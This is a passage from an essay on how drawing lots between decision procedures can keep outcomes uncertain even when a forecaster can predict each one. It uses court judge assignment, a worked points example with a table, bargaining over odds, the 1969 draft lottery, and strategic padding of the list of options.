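Choosing a procedure by lottery can keep the outcome unknown even when everyone can predict what each procedure would produce. US federal courts commonly assign cases to judges at random, so that litigants cannot choose a judge whose ruling they can predict. At some Texas courthouses, however, one judge hears nearly all the cases. In 2022 opponents of the abortion drug mifepristone sued in Amarillo, where they could expect to get Matthew Kacsmaryk, a judge known for his opposition to abortion. Kacsmaryk suspended the drug's approval the following April, although the Supreme Court later threw the case out.

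In March 2024 the federal courts' policymaking body recommended assigning such cases at random among all the judges in a district. This would stop plaintiffs from choosing a particular judge, but each judge would be as predictable as before, and plaintiffs could still choose a district where most of the judges are likely to side with them.

The same thing happens when A, B and C draw lots between P and Q, knowing that P will yield X and Q will yield Y. If the lottery has a chance *r* of picking P, group A expects 2 + 11*r* points, while B and C each expect 12 − 9*r*.

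| Chance of drawing P | Group A expects | Groups B and C each expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 1/3 | 5.7 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2/3 | 9.3 | 6 |
| 1 | 13 | 3 |

Choosing between P and Q with a fair coin is worth 7.5 points to every group. That is half a point less than each group expected from P before the forecast, because the coin picks the worse procedure half the time. Each group would still expect 7.5 points if the forecast were reversed, with P yielding Y and Q yielding X.

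But the groups now have a reason to fight over the odds. Before the forecast, one more percentage point in favour of P was worth 0.01 points to everybody, because P was slightly better on its merits. Now A gains 0.11 points from it, and B and C each lose 0.09. Each side can appeal to fairness to defend the odds that suit it. A can argue for a fair coin because there are two procedures, while B and C can argue for odds of one in three because only one of the three groups wants X.

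Under majority rule, B and C have no reason to accept any lottery, because they can adopt Q and get 12 points. They would accept one only if they had committed to it beforehand or needed A's consent. Suppose that adoption requires unanimity and that failing to agree would leave every group with five points. A will then accept any chance of P above about 27%, and B and C will accept any chance below about 78%. A fair coin falls within that range, but so do many other odds, so the groups have to bargain over which to use.

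A perfect forecaster cannot defeat a fair lottery if the draw is unpredictable and takes place after the groups have committed themselves. But organisers sometimes run the draw badly. In the US military draft lottery of December 1969, officials mixed the capsules poorly, and men born late in the year were more likely to get the low numbers that meant an early call-up. A capable forecaster could exploit much subtler flaws. Even a perfect draw hides the result only until it is held. If it picks P, then B and C know at once that they have lost, and the agreement has to hold from then on.

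If every acceptable procedure has an equal chance of being chosen, the groups will compete over which procedures are on the list. Group A could propose a second assembly, identical to P except that it meets in another city. If the second assembly would also yield X, adding it raises the chance of X from one-half to two-thirds. B could then propose a second panel of philosophers. Each addition may be reasonable, and a forecaster can tell each side which ones would help it. The groups can prevent this by fixing the list before anyone has a forecast, or by letting people with no stake in the answer write it.
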